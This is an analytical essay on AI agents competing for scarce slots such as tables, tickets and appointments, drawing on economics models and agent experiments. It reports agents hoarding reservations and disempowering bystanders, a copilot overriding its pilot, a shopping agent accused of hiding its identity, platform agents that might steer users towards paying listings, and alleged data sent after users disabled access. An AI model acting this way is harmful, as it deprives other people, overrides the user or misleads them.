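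Amazon instead compares shopping agents to delivery apps. After it blocked Muse in September 2026, a spokesperson said that agents should respect a business's decision about whether to take part, just as delivery apps have to respect a restaurant's. Amazon also claims that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta says that Muse can use a customer's password without seeing it.

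Worries about stolen passwords are a good reason to check an agent before admitting it. Amazon's complaint that agents bypass its pages is weaker, because those pages also serve Amazon's own interests. Perplexity argues that Amazon objects to agents mainly because they don't look at advertisements (The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). A website can sincerely fear fraud and also want to protect its income, and blocking agents can serve both purposes.

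In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose a right for account holders to let software use the permissions they already have. The user could withdraw the agent's authority at any time. The agent would act in her name and could do nothing she couldn't do herself. The right wouldn't cover an agent that defeated a CAPTCHA or ignored a site's limits on how often it could send requests.

Zhang and Xu compare what happens when the platform decides whether to let an agent in and when the user decides. When the platform decides, they worry about what economists call hold-up. Suppose a developer could spend $6 million on making an agent work well with a booking site, and users would pay $10 million for the result. The investment is worthwhile, but once the developer has made it, the site can demand half of the $10 million by threatening to block the agent. The developer would then lose $1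 million, so a developer who expects this never builds the agent.

Giving users an unconditional right to use agents solves that problem, but developers will spend too little on preventing their agents from harming the site or other customers, because they don't pay for all of that harm.

Zhang and Xu therefore favour certification. An agent that met standards on matters such as user consent, security and request rates would have a right to enter, and a site couldn't refuse it just for being automated. The site could still block any agent that didn't meet them. In their simulations, certification does better than leaving the decision entirely to either side, but they chose the numbers for illustration and don't claim to measure any real dispute.

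The proposal fits online shopping better than bookings that people compete for. An agent that books a restaurant's last table has done nothing unsafe, but another diner still goes without. A booking site needs to decide how much each customer may book, as well as how customers' agents should behave.

### One allowance per person

A possible compromise is to admit agents but tie each one to a verified person. It could work like this:

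1. A person proves to a bank, a government office or some other trusted body that she is real and hasn't already registered.
2. That body gives her a digital credential, which she can lend to an agent and take back.
3. Whenever she or an agent tries to book, the site checks the credential.
4. The site gives each credential one allowance for the event, such as one place in the queue and four tickets.

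If she runs three agents, they share the four tickets. The site no longer has to detect whether a request came from a person or a program. It also needs less information about her intentions, because a broker with one credential can buy only four tickets, however good his software is. The second step is sometimes called proof of personhood when the credential shows only that its holder is a unique human, without giving her name.

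Brokers could still pay other people for their allowances, much as Elite Events recruited "pullers" to buy tickets for it. They would do so more often when they stood to gain more per ticket. Key Investment Group gained about $14 a ticket on a Bruce Springsteen concert with a limit of four, so a full allowance was worth only about $56 to it, and few people would lend out their identity for a share of that. At the Taylor Swift concert where it gained $437 a ticket, an allowance of six was worth about $2,600, and plenty of people might lend their identity for $500. So the most popular shows would still need tickets that only the named buyer can use.

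The allowance also would not stop the race to book first, since a verified fan with a fast agent would still beat one who books by hand. To stop it, the site would need a lottery like the one proposed for visa appointments, with one entry per credential.

### Privacy and exclusion

If a credential used the same identifier for concerts, clinics and flat viewings, anyone who obtained the records could combine them into a detailed account of its owner's life. A better design gives each site a different code, so a ticket seller can recognise a returning customer but can't match her to a patient at a clinic. The sites would still learn a lot about her if they also asked for her name and card number.

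The agent may be a bigger risk to privacy than the credential, because it sees every site its owner uses. In November 2026 two Californians sued Perplexity, claiming that Comet sent the company the full address of each page they visited, even after they had turned off access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026) notes that a page address can contain search terms. These might reveal the illness of someone booking a medical appointment. No court has ruled on the claims.

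Verification also shuts out people who have no passport or smartphone, or whose papers a foreign ticket site won't recognise. If 2 per cent of a queue of 90,000 couldn't obtain a credential, that would exclude 1,800 people, most of them presumably real fans. A venue could set aside some seats for sale in person, but it would then have to stop brokers from sending people to buy them. A public office has a stronger duty than a venue to provide another route, because someone who can't book an appointment may lose the right to stay in the country.

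### Who writes the rules for agents

Whoever issues credentials or certifies agents would gain a lot of power. A ticket company could set standards that its partners meet easily but a small developer can't afford to meet. It might also have little interest in strict checks, as the FTC alleges of Ticketmaster.

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, look at how similar questions were settled for older tools meant to serve users, including ad blockers. In 2019 Google announced a change to how ad blockers would work in Chrome, without banning any of them. Until then, an ad blocker could inspect each request the browser made and decide whether to stop it. Under the new system, it had to give Chrome a limited list of rules in advance. Google said the change would improve security and speed, and developers still disagree about how much blocking power it removed. But a company that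 sells advertising had decided what ad blockers could do in its browser, and users who disliked the decision had to switch browsers.

With email filters, by contrast, inboxes became much cleaner, but people lost most of their ability to organise challenges to how the filters worked. Gamba and colleagues argue from this that a tool can improve for each user while users as a group lose influence over it.

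Gamba and colleagues see the same thing beginning with AI agents. Many agents connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024 and later gave to the Agentic AI Foundation. Companies that provide AI platforms sit on the foundation's governing board, while user groups have no formal place there. The researchers think the rules are new enough that they can still be changed.

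Limiting agents to one check for free slots every ten minutes may help protect a booking website, but it can also decide which company's customers get a table. If a large assistant has a direct feed from the booking company, it receives news of a cancellation at once, while an independent agent may not detect it until ten minutes later.

Giving users seats on the board would help, but they wouldn't all want the same thing. Unlike people who block advertisements, people who want the same table are competing with one another, and those with fast agents would probably vote for different rules from those who still book by telephone.

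## What models and experiments predict when everyone has an agent

When all 1,000 people in the earlier concert example bought the same $5 bot, nobody's chances improved. That bot had a fixed price, but someone with an AI agent can choose how much to spend on a booking, perhaps by paying for a faster model or letting the agent try more often. Her best choice depends on what her rivals spend. Economists have had a model for contests like this since 1980.

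### What ten rivals spend on one slot

In the economist Gordon Tullock's model, *n* people want one slot that is worth *V* to each of them. They all spend money trying to get it, and nobody gets the money back. Each person's chance of winning equals her share of the total spending, so someone who spends $20 when the others spend $80 between them has a 20 per cent chance.

If she spends *x* and the others spend *S* in total, her expected gain is

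*V* × *x*/(*x* + *S*) − *x*.

An extra dollar raises her chance of winning by about *S*/(*x* + *S*)². She does best to keep spending until that extra chance is worth exactly a dollar, which happens when

*V* × *S*/(*x* + *S*)² = 1.

If the rivals are all alike, they spend the same amount, so *S* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Putting that into the equation gives *x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² for each person, and *V*(*n* − 1)/*n* for all of them together. For a slot worth $100, the results are:

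| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Expected prize per person | Expected gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 | $50 | $50 | $25 |
| 5 | $16 | $80 | $20 | $4 |
| 10 | $9 | $90 | $10 | $1 |
| 100 | $0.99 | $99 | $1 | $0.01 |

When ten people compete, each spends $9 for an expected prize of $10. A free lottery would give each the same 10 per cent chance without the $9 expense. None of them can do better by changing only her own spending. If she spends nothing, she has no chance of winning, and if she doubles her spending to $18, her expected gain falls from $1 to about 18 cents.

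The result depends heavily on the assumption that chances are proportional to spending. In a pure speed race, the fastest request wins, however small its lead. Identical rivals then have no single best amount to spend, and in equilibrium they together spend the full $100 on average. In a lottery that checks identities, extra spending barely improves a person's chances, so people have little reason to spend.

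The model also assumes that all the spending is an extra cost, but someone who already pays for an assistant may spend only a few more cents on each booking. Some of what she pays is profit for the company that makes the assistant, which is a transfer rather than waste. The waste is the computing power, engineers' time and load on the booking site.

A limit on spending helps everyone in this model. If a rule capped spending at $1 each, all ten rivals would spend $1, keep their 10 per cent chance and expect to gain $9. Limits on job applications can work the same way.

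### When one agent is better than the rest

Suppose one of the ten has an agent that makes each dollar she spends count as much as two of a rival's. In the new equilibrium, she spends about $25 and wins 53 per cent of the time, and her expected gain rises from $1 to almost $28. The other nine partly give up. They cut their spending to about $5 each, and their chances fall to 5.3 per cent each. Total spending therefore drops from $90 to about $70. Contestants can waste less money overall when their agents are unequal, even though the chances are divided much less fairly.

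If a second person gets the better agent, the remaining eight do best by spending nothing. The two owners each spend $25 and win half the time. As more people buy it, each owner's net gain shrinks, reaching $4 when five have it. When all ten have it, each is back to spending $9 for a net gain of $1.

Real people wouldn't follow this so exactly. A learner who needs a driving test won't stop trying just because two strangers have better software, and trying takes little effort. The tendency is still worrying for public services. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) names appointment slots among the things that well-resourced users' agents might monopolise, and suggests that platforms could respond with caps or priority queues.

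### Share trading

Share trading shows what can happen when the fastest competitors all use software. Eric Budish, who also studied Ticketmaster's auctions, examined it with Peter Cramton and John Shim in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), using a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York that both follow the S&P 500 share index. When the price of one jumps, the price of the other may take a few thousandths of a second to follow, and whoever trades first at the old price makes an almost certain profit.

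Traders can profit when the prices of two investments that track the S&P 500, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York, briefly diverge. From 2005 to 2011, competition to trade faster cut the typical length of these opportunities from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from catching one hardly changed. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that this pair of investments alone offered about $75 million a year. One company spent around $300 million on a fibre-optic cable between the two cities that cut about 3 milliseconds from the round trip.

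They blame the rule that exchanges process orders one at a time. Even if every firm receives news at the same moment, one firm's order has to arrive first. A firm that has offered to sell shares at the old price will try to cancel its offer, but many others are trying to accept it, so the firm usually loses the race. To cover these losses, firms charge other investors slightly more to trade.

The proposed remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, then trades them all at a single price. Suppose one firm is a tenth of a millisecond faster than another. Its lead matters only if news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond before the auction, which happens about one time in a thousand. Otherwise both firms' orders are in the same batch, and the firm offering the better price trades first.

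*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), by Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill, measured how common these races are. Ordinary market data show only the winners, so the researchers used the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange over about nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts. They found roughly one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They accounted for about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms had more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

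The average race was worth very little, but the total was large. The researchers estimate that the races cost investors about 0.5 pence for every £100 traded, and that ending them would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide, but this figure is much less certain because they extrapolated it from one exchange.

Races between trading firms are only partly comparable to people booking tables or tests. A trading firm can profit from hundreds of races a day, so a small advantage in speed is worth a large investment. Someone who wants a table on Saturday stops once she has one, so she would never pay for a faster cable, but a company whose assistant books for a million diners might.

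A restaurant also has less reason than an exchange to change its rules. Slow traders make trading more expensive for everyone who uses the exchange, but a restaurant that gives its last table to the fastest diner still fills the table. If it did handle requests in batches, it would have to choose the winners by lottery or sell to the highest bidder.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, think something like the race for speed in financial trading could reach consumers. They expect personal AI assistants to negotiate with one another at ever higher speeds because each user wants the best deal. This is plausible where an assistant can keep improving an offer, but less so for a visa appointment at a fixed price, where there is nothing to negotiate.

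### Seven small models and a shared resource

No experiment seems to have tested what happens when a whole population uses AI agents to book real slots. The closest experiments use a game named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each player wants to go only if the bar isn't too crowded, and has to decide without knowing what the others will do. If they all expect the bar to be empty, they all go and it is crowded.

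*Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) describes the economist Brian Arthur's original version, in which the bar has 60 seats. Each simulated customer had a few simple rules for predicting attendance and followed whichever had worked best recently. Average attendance settled at the bar's capacity because the customers used different rules and so didn't all make the same prediction.

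Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested a similar game with language models. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to use a shared resource that had room for between one and six of them. If it had room for all the agents that tried to use it, they each gained a point and the others each lost one. If too many tried, the resource overloaded and the scores were reversed.

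The agents ran on six small models from three families, GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, with one GPT-2 model used twice. They made their choices in four steps:

1. The model received a list of how many agents had tried in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4,".
2. It gave a probability for each possible next number.
3. A separate program added up the probabilities of the numbers that would fit within capacity. The result was the model's estimate that there would be room.
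4. The agent then followed or opposed that estimate, depending on a setting called its disposition, and a weighted coin flip decided whether it tried.

If the model gave a 70 per cent chance that there would be room, an agent set to follow it completely had a 70 per cent chance of trying, and one set to oppose it completely had a 30 per cent chance.

Johnson varied four things: how scarce the resource was, whether the models differed, whether the agents adjusted their dispositions after winning or losing, and whether they could form groups, which he calls tribes. He compared five levels of sophistication at each capacity. He calculated the results for the first two levels mathematically and ran the other three 20 times, with 500 rounds in each run.

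| Level | Agents | Learning | Tribes | Overload when places are scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical coin flips | No | No | Lowest |
| 2 | Identical models | Yes | No | Highest |
| 3 | Different models | No | No | Between levels 1 and 5 |
| 4 | Different models | Yes | No | High |
| 5 | Different models | Yes | Yes | High, but below level 4 |

The order changed when there were four or more places for the seven agents. Levels 4 and 5 then did best, and their overload fell almost to zero when places were plentiful. With only one place, the level 5 agents overloaded the system in 91.5 per cent of rounds.

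Johnson explains this by the size of the tribes. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. Three agents acting together are enough to overload a system with two places, but they fit easily when there are four. Tribes still helped when places were scarce, because without them even more agents might move together, but they made overload slightly worse when places were plentiful. In a test with 15 agents, tribes reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40 per cent of the agents, and raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for 67 per cent.

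### What the small models can tell us

The title's claim about intelligence is stronger than the evidence. The level 1 agents were supposed to be the simplest, but Johnson set their probability of trying for a place so that the expected number of attempts equalled the number of places. With seven agents and one place, each agent tried with a probability of one in seven, which gives an overload rate of only about 26 per cent. Choosing that probability required knowing the capacity and the number of agents, and the agents at higher levels knew neither. The comparison therefore shows the value of a well-chosen random rule at least as much as the harm of intelligence.

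Empty places are also a problem for businesses such as restaurants. When places were plentiful, the level 5 agents avoided overload partly by leaving some empty. Usually only three or four of them tried, even when there was room for more.

An agent can "win" this game without getting a place. When there was only one place, agents that followed their model's prediction won 84.2 per cent of the time, which Johnson describes as individuals profiting while the system fails. But the system was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, and only agents that held back could win those rounds. The agents that followed the prediction must therefore have won at least three-quarters of all rounds by staying away.

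An overload in Johnson's game is bad for everyone who tried, whereas if 1,000 people request 100 concert seats, 100 of them still get in. The game is closer to a booking website that crashes when too many agents check it at once, or to Johnson's own example of a crowded wireless channel in a hospital.

The models are a more obvious limitation. The largest had 410 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which is tiny by current standards. The models only predicted the next number in a list, and Johnson's program handled everything else. They didn't read the rules or reason about what the others would do. Johnson argues that small models suit devices such as cars and medical equipment that can't rely on an internet connection, but a person's booking assistant will usually run on a much more capable model in a data centre. He also programmed the mechanism that formed the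 tribes, and he says it is still an open question whether agents would form them on their own.

### Larger models in the same game

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested the game with commercial models. The agents had the rules, the number of players and the number of places. With four agents and two places, GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had tossed a fair coin, the rate would have been 31.25 per cent.

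The coin toss is a harsh standard because Mori and Johnson told the agents to maximise their own points. Under the game's scoring, an agent facing three coin-tossers wins half the time if it tries and one time in eight if it holds back, so it should try more often. If all four agents reason this way and choose at random, the equilibrium is for each to try about 65 per cent of the time. The system then overloads in about 57 per cent of rounds, close to the smaller models' 53.8 per cent. On this view, much of the overload comes from agents pursuing their own interests, and only the larger models did noticeably worse than selfishness alone would predict.

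Even that difference between large and small models is uncertain. Mori and Johnson changed several things at once across their 43 runs, including the agents' personalities and how randomness entered their choices, and they warn that this could explain part of the gap. They also report that 19 of the 20 agents in the large-model runs with four players belonged to a group that contributed to overloads in only about a fifth of rounds on average. That is hard to reconcile with an overload rate of 72.5 per cent, because at least three of the four agents must have tried in every overloaded round.

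The instructions had a much clearer effect. With three agents and one place, large models told to be optimistic overloaded the system 89 per cent of the time. Those told to be cautious did so 25 per cent of the time, about as often as agents choosing at random with well-chosen odds would. But caution was bad for the individual agent. Across all the runs, the longest stretch without a place averaged 73.5 rounds for the group of agents that rarely tried, and three of them never got a place in 100 rounds. A person choosing an assistant therefore has little reason to pick one that holds back for everyone else's sake.

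Letting agents talk to one another may help somewhat. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) studied a version of the problem in which agents could communicate. According to Mori and Johnson, the 20 agents formed social groups, and attendance hovered slightly above capacity.

### The danger of similar agents

The better-supported lesson from these games is that agents shouldn't all behave alike. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 10 per cent chance of requesting one of 100 places on a given day. If they decide independently, the number of requests will usually be within about 10 of 100. If their decisions are even slightly correlated, it varies much more. The variance, the square of the typical deviation, is

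*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*],

where *N* is the number of agents, *p* is each one's chance of making a request and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of only 0.05, the typical deviation rises from about 9 to about 68. One day might bring 40 requests and the next 170.

More recent models have the same problem when they choose among several options. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated 50 companies that used agents to hire road hauliers. The agents ran on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and chose among 20 hauliers every day for 30 days. On the first day, as many as 38 of the 50 agents made the same haulier their first choice. They had read similar information and reached the same conclusion without copying one another.

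The haulier couldn't carry all those loads, so most went to the agents' second or third choices. Its price then rose, which encouraged agents to try its competitors. Restaurants rarely raise prices this quickly, so a similar rush for tables might last longer.

Ezaki and colleagues tested several ways of spreading out the requests. Showing each haulier's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third and doubled the customers' gains. Shuffling the list or using models from several companies had no clear effect. It is surprising that using different models didn't help, since variety was so important in Arthur's bar, but the models may rate hauliers similarly.

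This is encouraging for restaurants, because a booking platform could easily tell assistants which places still have tables. But better information worked by moving requests from full hauliers to emptier ones, and the hauliers together had about 30 per cent more capacity than the customers were expected to need. It can't help in the same way when a concert is sold out, because there are no spare seats.

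### The hopeful case

Agents can also make better use of the places that exist. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents will make it much cheaper to find out what people want, check who they are and enforce agreements. If that happens, it will become practical to share out places in ways that used to take people too much effort.

Suppose two driving test slots are free, one on Monday and one on Friday. Ann can only manage Monday and Bea can only manage Friday. If the test centre assigns the slots at random, half the time both women get a day they can't use. If it first asks which days suit them, both can take their tests. If there were 200 combinations of date and test centre, few people would rank them all, but an agent with access to its user's calendar could do so in seconds.

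The agency could then draw learners in random order and give each the highest choice on her list that was still free. Speed wouldn't matter, and nobody would gain by lying about her preferences. The number of tests would be the same, but more people would get one that suited them.

Flats and jobs are harder because the landlord or employer has preferences too. Shahidi and colleagues suggest using deferred acceptance, a method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. It works as follows:

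1. Each applicant's agent applies to her first choice.
2. Each landlord provisionally keeps the applicant he likes best and rejects the others.
3. Rejected applicants apply to the next choice on their lists. A landlord can drop the applicant he was keeping if a better one arrives.
4. When no one has anywhere left to apply, the provisional matches become final.

Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer flat A to flat B, while Cleo prefers B. The landlord of A likes Ben best, and the landlord of B likes Ana best and then Cleo. Ana and Ben apply for A, and Cleo applies for B. A's landlord keeps Ben, so Ana applies for B and displaces Cleo. Cleo then applies for A and is rejected by its landlord, who prefers Ben. Ben gets A and Ana gets B, and neither landlord would prefer a different tenant. Cleo gets no flat because there are only two.

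The method would reduce pointless applications and the rush to apply first. Applicants always do best by giving their true rankings, although landlords may still gain by misrepresenting theirs. The method works well only if almost everyone in the market takes part and accepts the result, but landlords who can privately offer their flats the day before the match will often do so.

A sophisticated matching method also needs agents that represent people faithfully. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between an agent that a user brings and one that a platform lends her. The platform's agent may have better access to listings, but it could also steer her towards those that pay the platform most. If it does, the method will work from a false list of what she wants.

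Like the appointment lottery, these methods need identity checks. Shahidi and colleagues mention iris scans as one form of proof of personhood, but such systems are of limited use unless a large share of the population joins. Their chapter's argument is mostly theoretical, and they treat the overall effect of agents on welfare as an open question.

### Equal budgets for agents

A random draw gives the same chance to someone who would quite like a table and someone who has planned a birthday around it. In an auction, people can bid more for what they want more, but those with more money have an advantage. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each user's agent the same amount of a special currency to spend. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people starting with equal resources and bidding for what they wanted.

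Suppose Ada and Ben each have 100 credits, and both want a beach flat in August and a concert ticket. Ada's agent bids 80 for the flat and 20 for the ticket, while Ben's bids 40 and 60. Ada gets the flat and has 20 credits left, and Ben gets the ticket and has 40 left. If the bids reflect what they want, neither would swap with the other, so the result passes what Dworkin called the envy test. Tomašev and colleagues also describe agents that pay one another directly, so that a user who gives up a holiday flat receives credits to spend on something she needs more.

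The test is harder to pass when everyone wants the same thing. If both people want the flat and nothing else on offer, their agents each bid 100 credits and one loses. The loser keeps her credits, but she will envy the winner unless she can spend them on something almost as good. The scheme therefore needs a wide range of goods, or credits that keep their value until next summer. It would work much better for tables at many restaurants over a year than for a single Taylor Swift concert.

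The credits would also have to be hard to buy with ordinary money. If Ada could sell hers for $50, richer people would soon have more credits than poorer ones, and resellers would pay people for theirs. Tomašev and colleagues think some exchange with ordinary currencies might be necessary, but they want rules for it.

Agents with equal budgets can still differ in skill. A better agent may time its bids better, and Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They also acknowledge that people without agents would need some other way to take part. A public office could give everyone the same basic bidding program, but it would have to persuade people to use it instead of a better one.

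### Whether congestion cancels the gains

When searching takes little effort, an agent can look at every flat in a city. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) asks whether the resulting congestion could erase the gains from easier search, but leaves the question open.

Suppose 100 renters each contact 5 landlords by hand. Each enquiry costs the renter $5 in time and costs the landlord $2 to read, so the renters spend $2,500 in total and the landlords spend $1,000. Agents then reduce the renter's cost to 10 cents per enquiry, and each renter contacts 50 landlords.

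| | By hand | Agents for renters | Agents on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Renters' costs | $2,500 | $500 | $500 |
| Landlords' costs | $1,000 | $10,000 | $500 |
| Total | $3,500 | $10,500 | $1,000 |

The renters save $2,000, but the landlords' costs rise by $9,000. The market as a whole gains only if the wider search improves matches by at least $7,000 in total, or $70 for each renter. If landlords also have software that reads an enquiry for 10 cents, the total cost falls below its original level, provided the software chooses as well as a person would. As in hiring, a large number of unsuitable applicants can make the shortlist worse even when their enquiries are cheap to read.

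Agents may also keep more options open, because they lose nothing by waiting. Shahidi and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that starts negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. If 100 diners each have an agent that reserves three tables for Saturday and cancels two that afternoon, they hold 300 tables for most of the week. This makes it harder for everyone to find a table, even though the restaurants could serve them all. A small fee for late cancellation would discourage this.

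Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, model customers who arrive one after another and learn from earlier customers' experiences. They prove that easier search makes customers better off in the long run, provided customers can check the same things as before. But the model has no shortages. Every firm remains available to each new customer, so one customer's booking with a caterer can't prevent another's.

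Even without congestion, wider search helps only if the agent represents its user's preferences well. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. The clones can search an unlimited population, but they represent their owners imperfectly. When enough qualities matter, people do better by meeting just two others in person. A concert seat has few qualities that matter, so an agent can easily judge whether it is a good one, but thousands of other agents can easily pick the same seat.

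## Agents that maximise their own user's options

An agent that searches or books for someone has to know what she wants, and it may get this wrong. Some researchers have therefore built assistants that try to give the user as many options as possible, so that she can pursue her goal without the assistant having to guess it. This can work well for one person, but when several people want the same slots, giving one person more options may leave another with fewer.

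### Helping without guessing

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that controls several doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers that she wants B and opens only B. A robot that tried to widen her options would open both B and C. It would leave door A shut because she can't fit through it, and door D because it leads to the same place as C.

Researchers tested this idea in a simulated grid where an assistant could move heavy blocks that trapped a person. In one version, with four blocks around the person, an assistant that tried to infer which of two goals the person had always succeeded when one of them was the true goal, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When neither was the true goal, the person reached it in only 55 per cent of trials. Sometimes the assistant put a block on top of the goal, then waited for more evidence from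 the person, who could no longer move towards it. The assistant that widened the person's options succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps.

Guessing the user's goal therefore works better when there are few possible goals and the assistant knows them all. This is true for many booking assistants, because a user who asks for a table for two at eight o'clock has already said what she wants.

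Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with help from a software copilot. They landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with a copilot trained with a reward for keeping the craft controllable, and 17 per cent of the time with one trained without it. But when this reward was too large, the copilot tended to hover and override the pilot.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect such help to work. It proves that, over a long enough period, widening a person's options raises the minimum level of success they can expect on average. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over every situation and that they can eventually reach all of them. Diners' goals aren't spread evenly, since someone may badly want a table at one restaurant and have no interest in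 the next ten.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a coding assistant to write the predictable next stretch of a program and stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. In a small study, 18 participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78 per cent of the time. Each programmer worked alone, so the assistant could not reduce anyone else's options.

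### Counting options in bits

Empowerment is an attempt to measure a kind of preparedness. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the example of a corkscrew in *Empowerment*. Most people would say it is better to own one, even with no bottle to open, because it's good to be prepared.

The measure uses mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *A* is a person's action and *S* is the situation she later observes, it is

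*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*).

Here *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the later situation, in bits, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what she did. Empowerment is the largest value that *I*(*A*; *S*) can take over all the ways she might choose her actions. An action can be a sequence of steps.

When each action has one certain result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different outcomes the user can bring about. Two outcomes give 1 bit, four give 2 bits and eight give 3.

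Chance reduces empowerment. A fan who can choose between taking a concert seat and staying home has 1 bit of empowerment. If she can only enter a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of winning, she has about 0.055 bits, because entering rarely changes the outcome.

Effective empowerment is the same mutual information, calculated from the policy a person actually follows instead of the policy that maximises it. Suppose a diner can choose any of three tables or stay home, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If she stays home half the time and otherwise splits her visits evenly between two of the tables, her effective empowerment is 1.5 bits. If she always sits at the same table, it is zero. Myers and colleagues use this version partly because an assistant can estimate it from observed behaviour.

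### Eight tables and two diners

Suppose a restaurant has eight tables left on Saturday and two people, A and B, might want one. Staying home also counts as an outcome. If A's agent reserves all eight tables, A can choose among nine outcomes, which is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. B can only stay home, which is log₂ 1, or zero bits.

| Tables A can choose from | Tables B can choose from | A's bits | B's bits | Total |
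|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 3.17 | 0 | 3.17 |
| 7 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.81 | 1.58 | 4.39 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 4.64 |

An agent that maximises A's empowerment books all eight tables. The last table adds only 0.17 bits for A but takes away B's only chance of dinner there. A can use only one table, so her bookings could leave up to seven empty unless her agent releases them in time. If A and B were the only diners, six would have been empty anyway, but on a busy night the restaurant could have filled all seven.

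This example treats each table as a different outcome. If A cares only about whether she eats out, there are just two outcomes, and one table gives her the full 1 bit. Her agent then has no reason to hold the other seven. Salge and colleagues use a grid with a movable box to show that empowerment depends on which differences an agent can perceive. If the agent can't perceive the box, being able to push it doesn't increase the agent's empowerment.

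The developer of a booking agent could therefore prevent some hoarding by having the agent ignore trivial differences between tables. But the difference between a table at six and one at nine matters to a user who is waiting to hear from a babysitter, so her agent would still have a reason to hold both.

### What happens to a bystander

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how assistants that maximise their user's options affect a bystander, meaning a person affected by an AI agent that works for someone else. In their example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to organise their work, even if the assistant intends no harm.

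Their definition of harm is counterfactual. They compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same place, with the same user and the same bystander:

*D* = *J*(reference assistant) − *J*(trained assistant).

*J* is the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over time, with later moments counting slightly less. If *D* is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered her, meaning that her own actions matter less. This can happen even if she still gets where she wants to go, for example because someone else takes her there.

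Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which this must happen. They call an assistant's action a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment over time and lowers the bystander's by at least *δ*. Let *η* be how much more the trained assistant uses such actions than the reference assistant does, added up over time. Let *ε* be the most that all its other differences in behaviour could give back to the bystander. Then:

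If *ηδ* > *ε*, then *D* > 0.

Suppose the trained assistant takes four extra trade-off actions, each removing at least 0.5 bits from the bystander, and its other behaviour gives her back at most 1.5 bits. She then loses at least 0.5 bits overall. The theorem does little more than add up these gains and losses, and it doesn't predict how often assistants will behave this way. Yang and colleagues ran simulations to find that out.

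Each simulation used a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes in the way. The user and the bystander each walked towards a target square, and a new target appeared when they reached it. The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three steps and another to help her reach her goal. They call the second method goal inference, although that assistant could observe the goal. Neither assistant's training took the bystander's empowerment into account.

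Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push a box next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull a box next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
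| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made little difference when the assistant could only move boxes next to it. The gaps in the first two rows could easily be chance, but those in the last two are too large for that. Greater ability didn't always lead to more harm. Under the empowerment objective, the rate fell from 56 to 31 per cent when the assistant could move boxes from a distance, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

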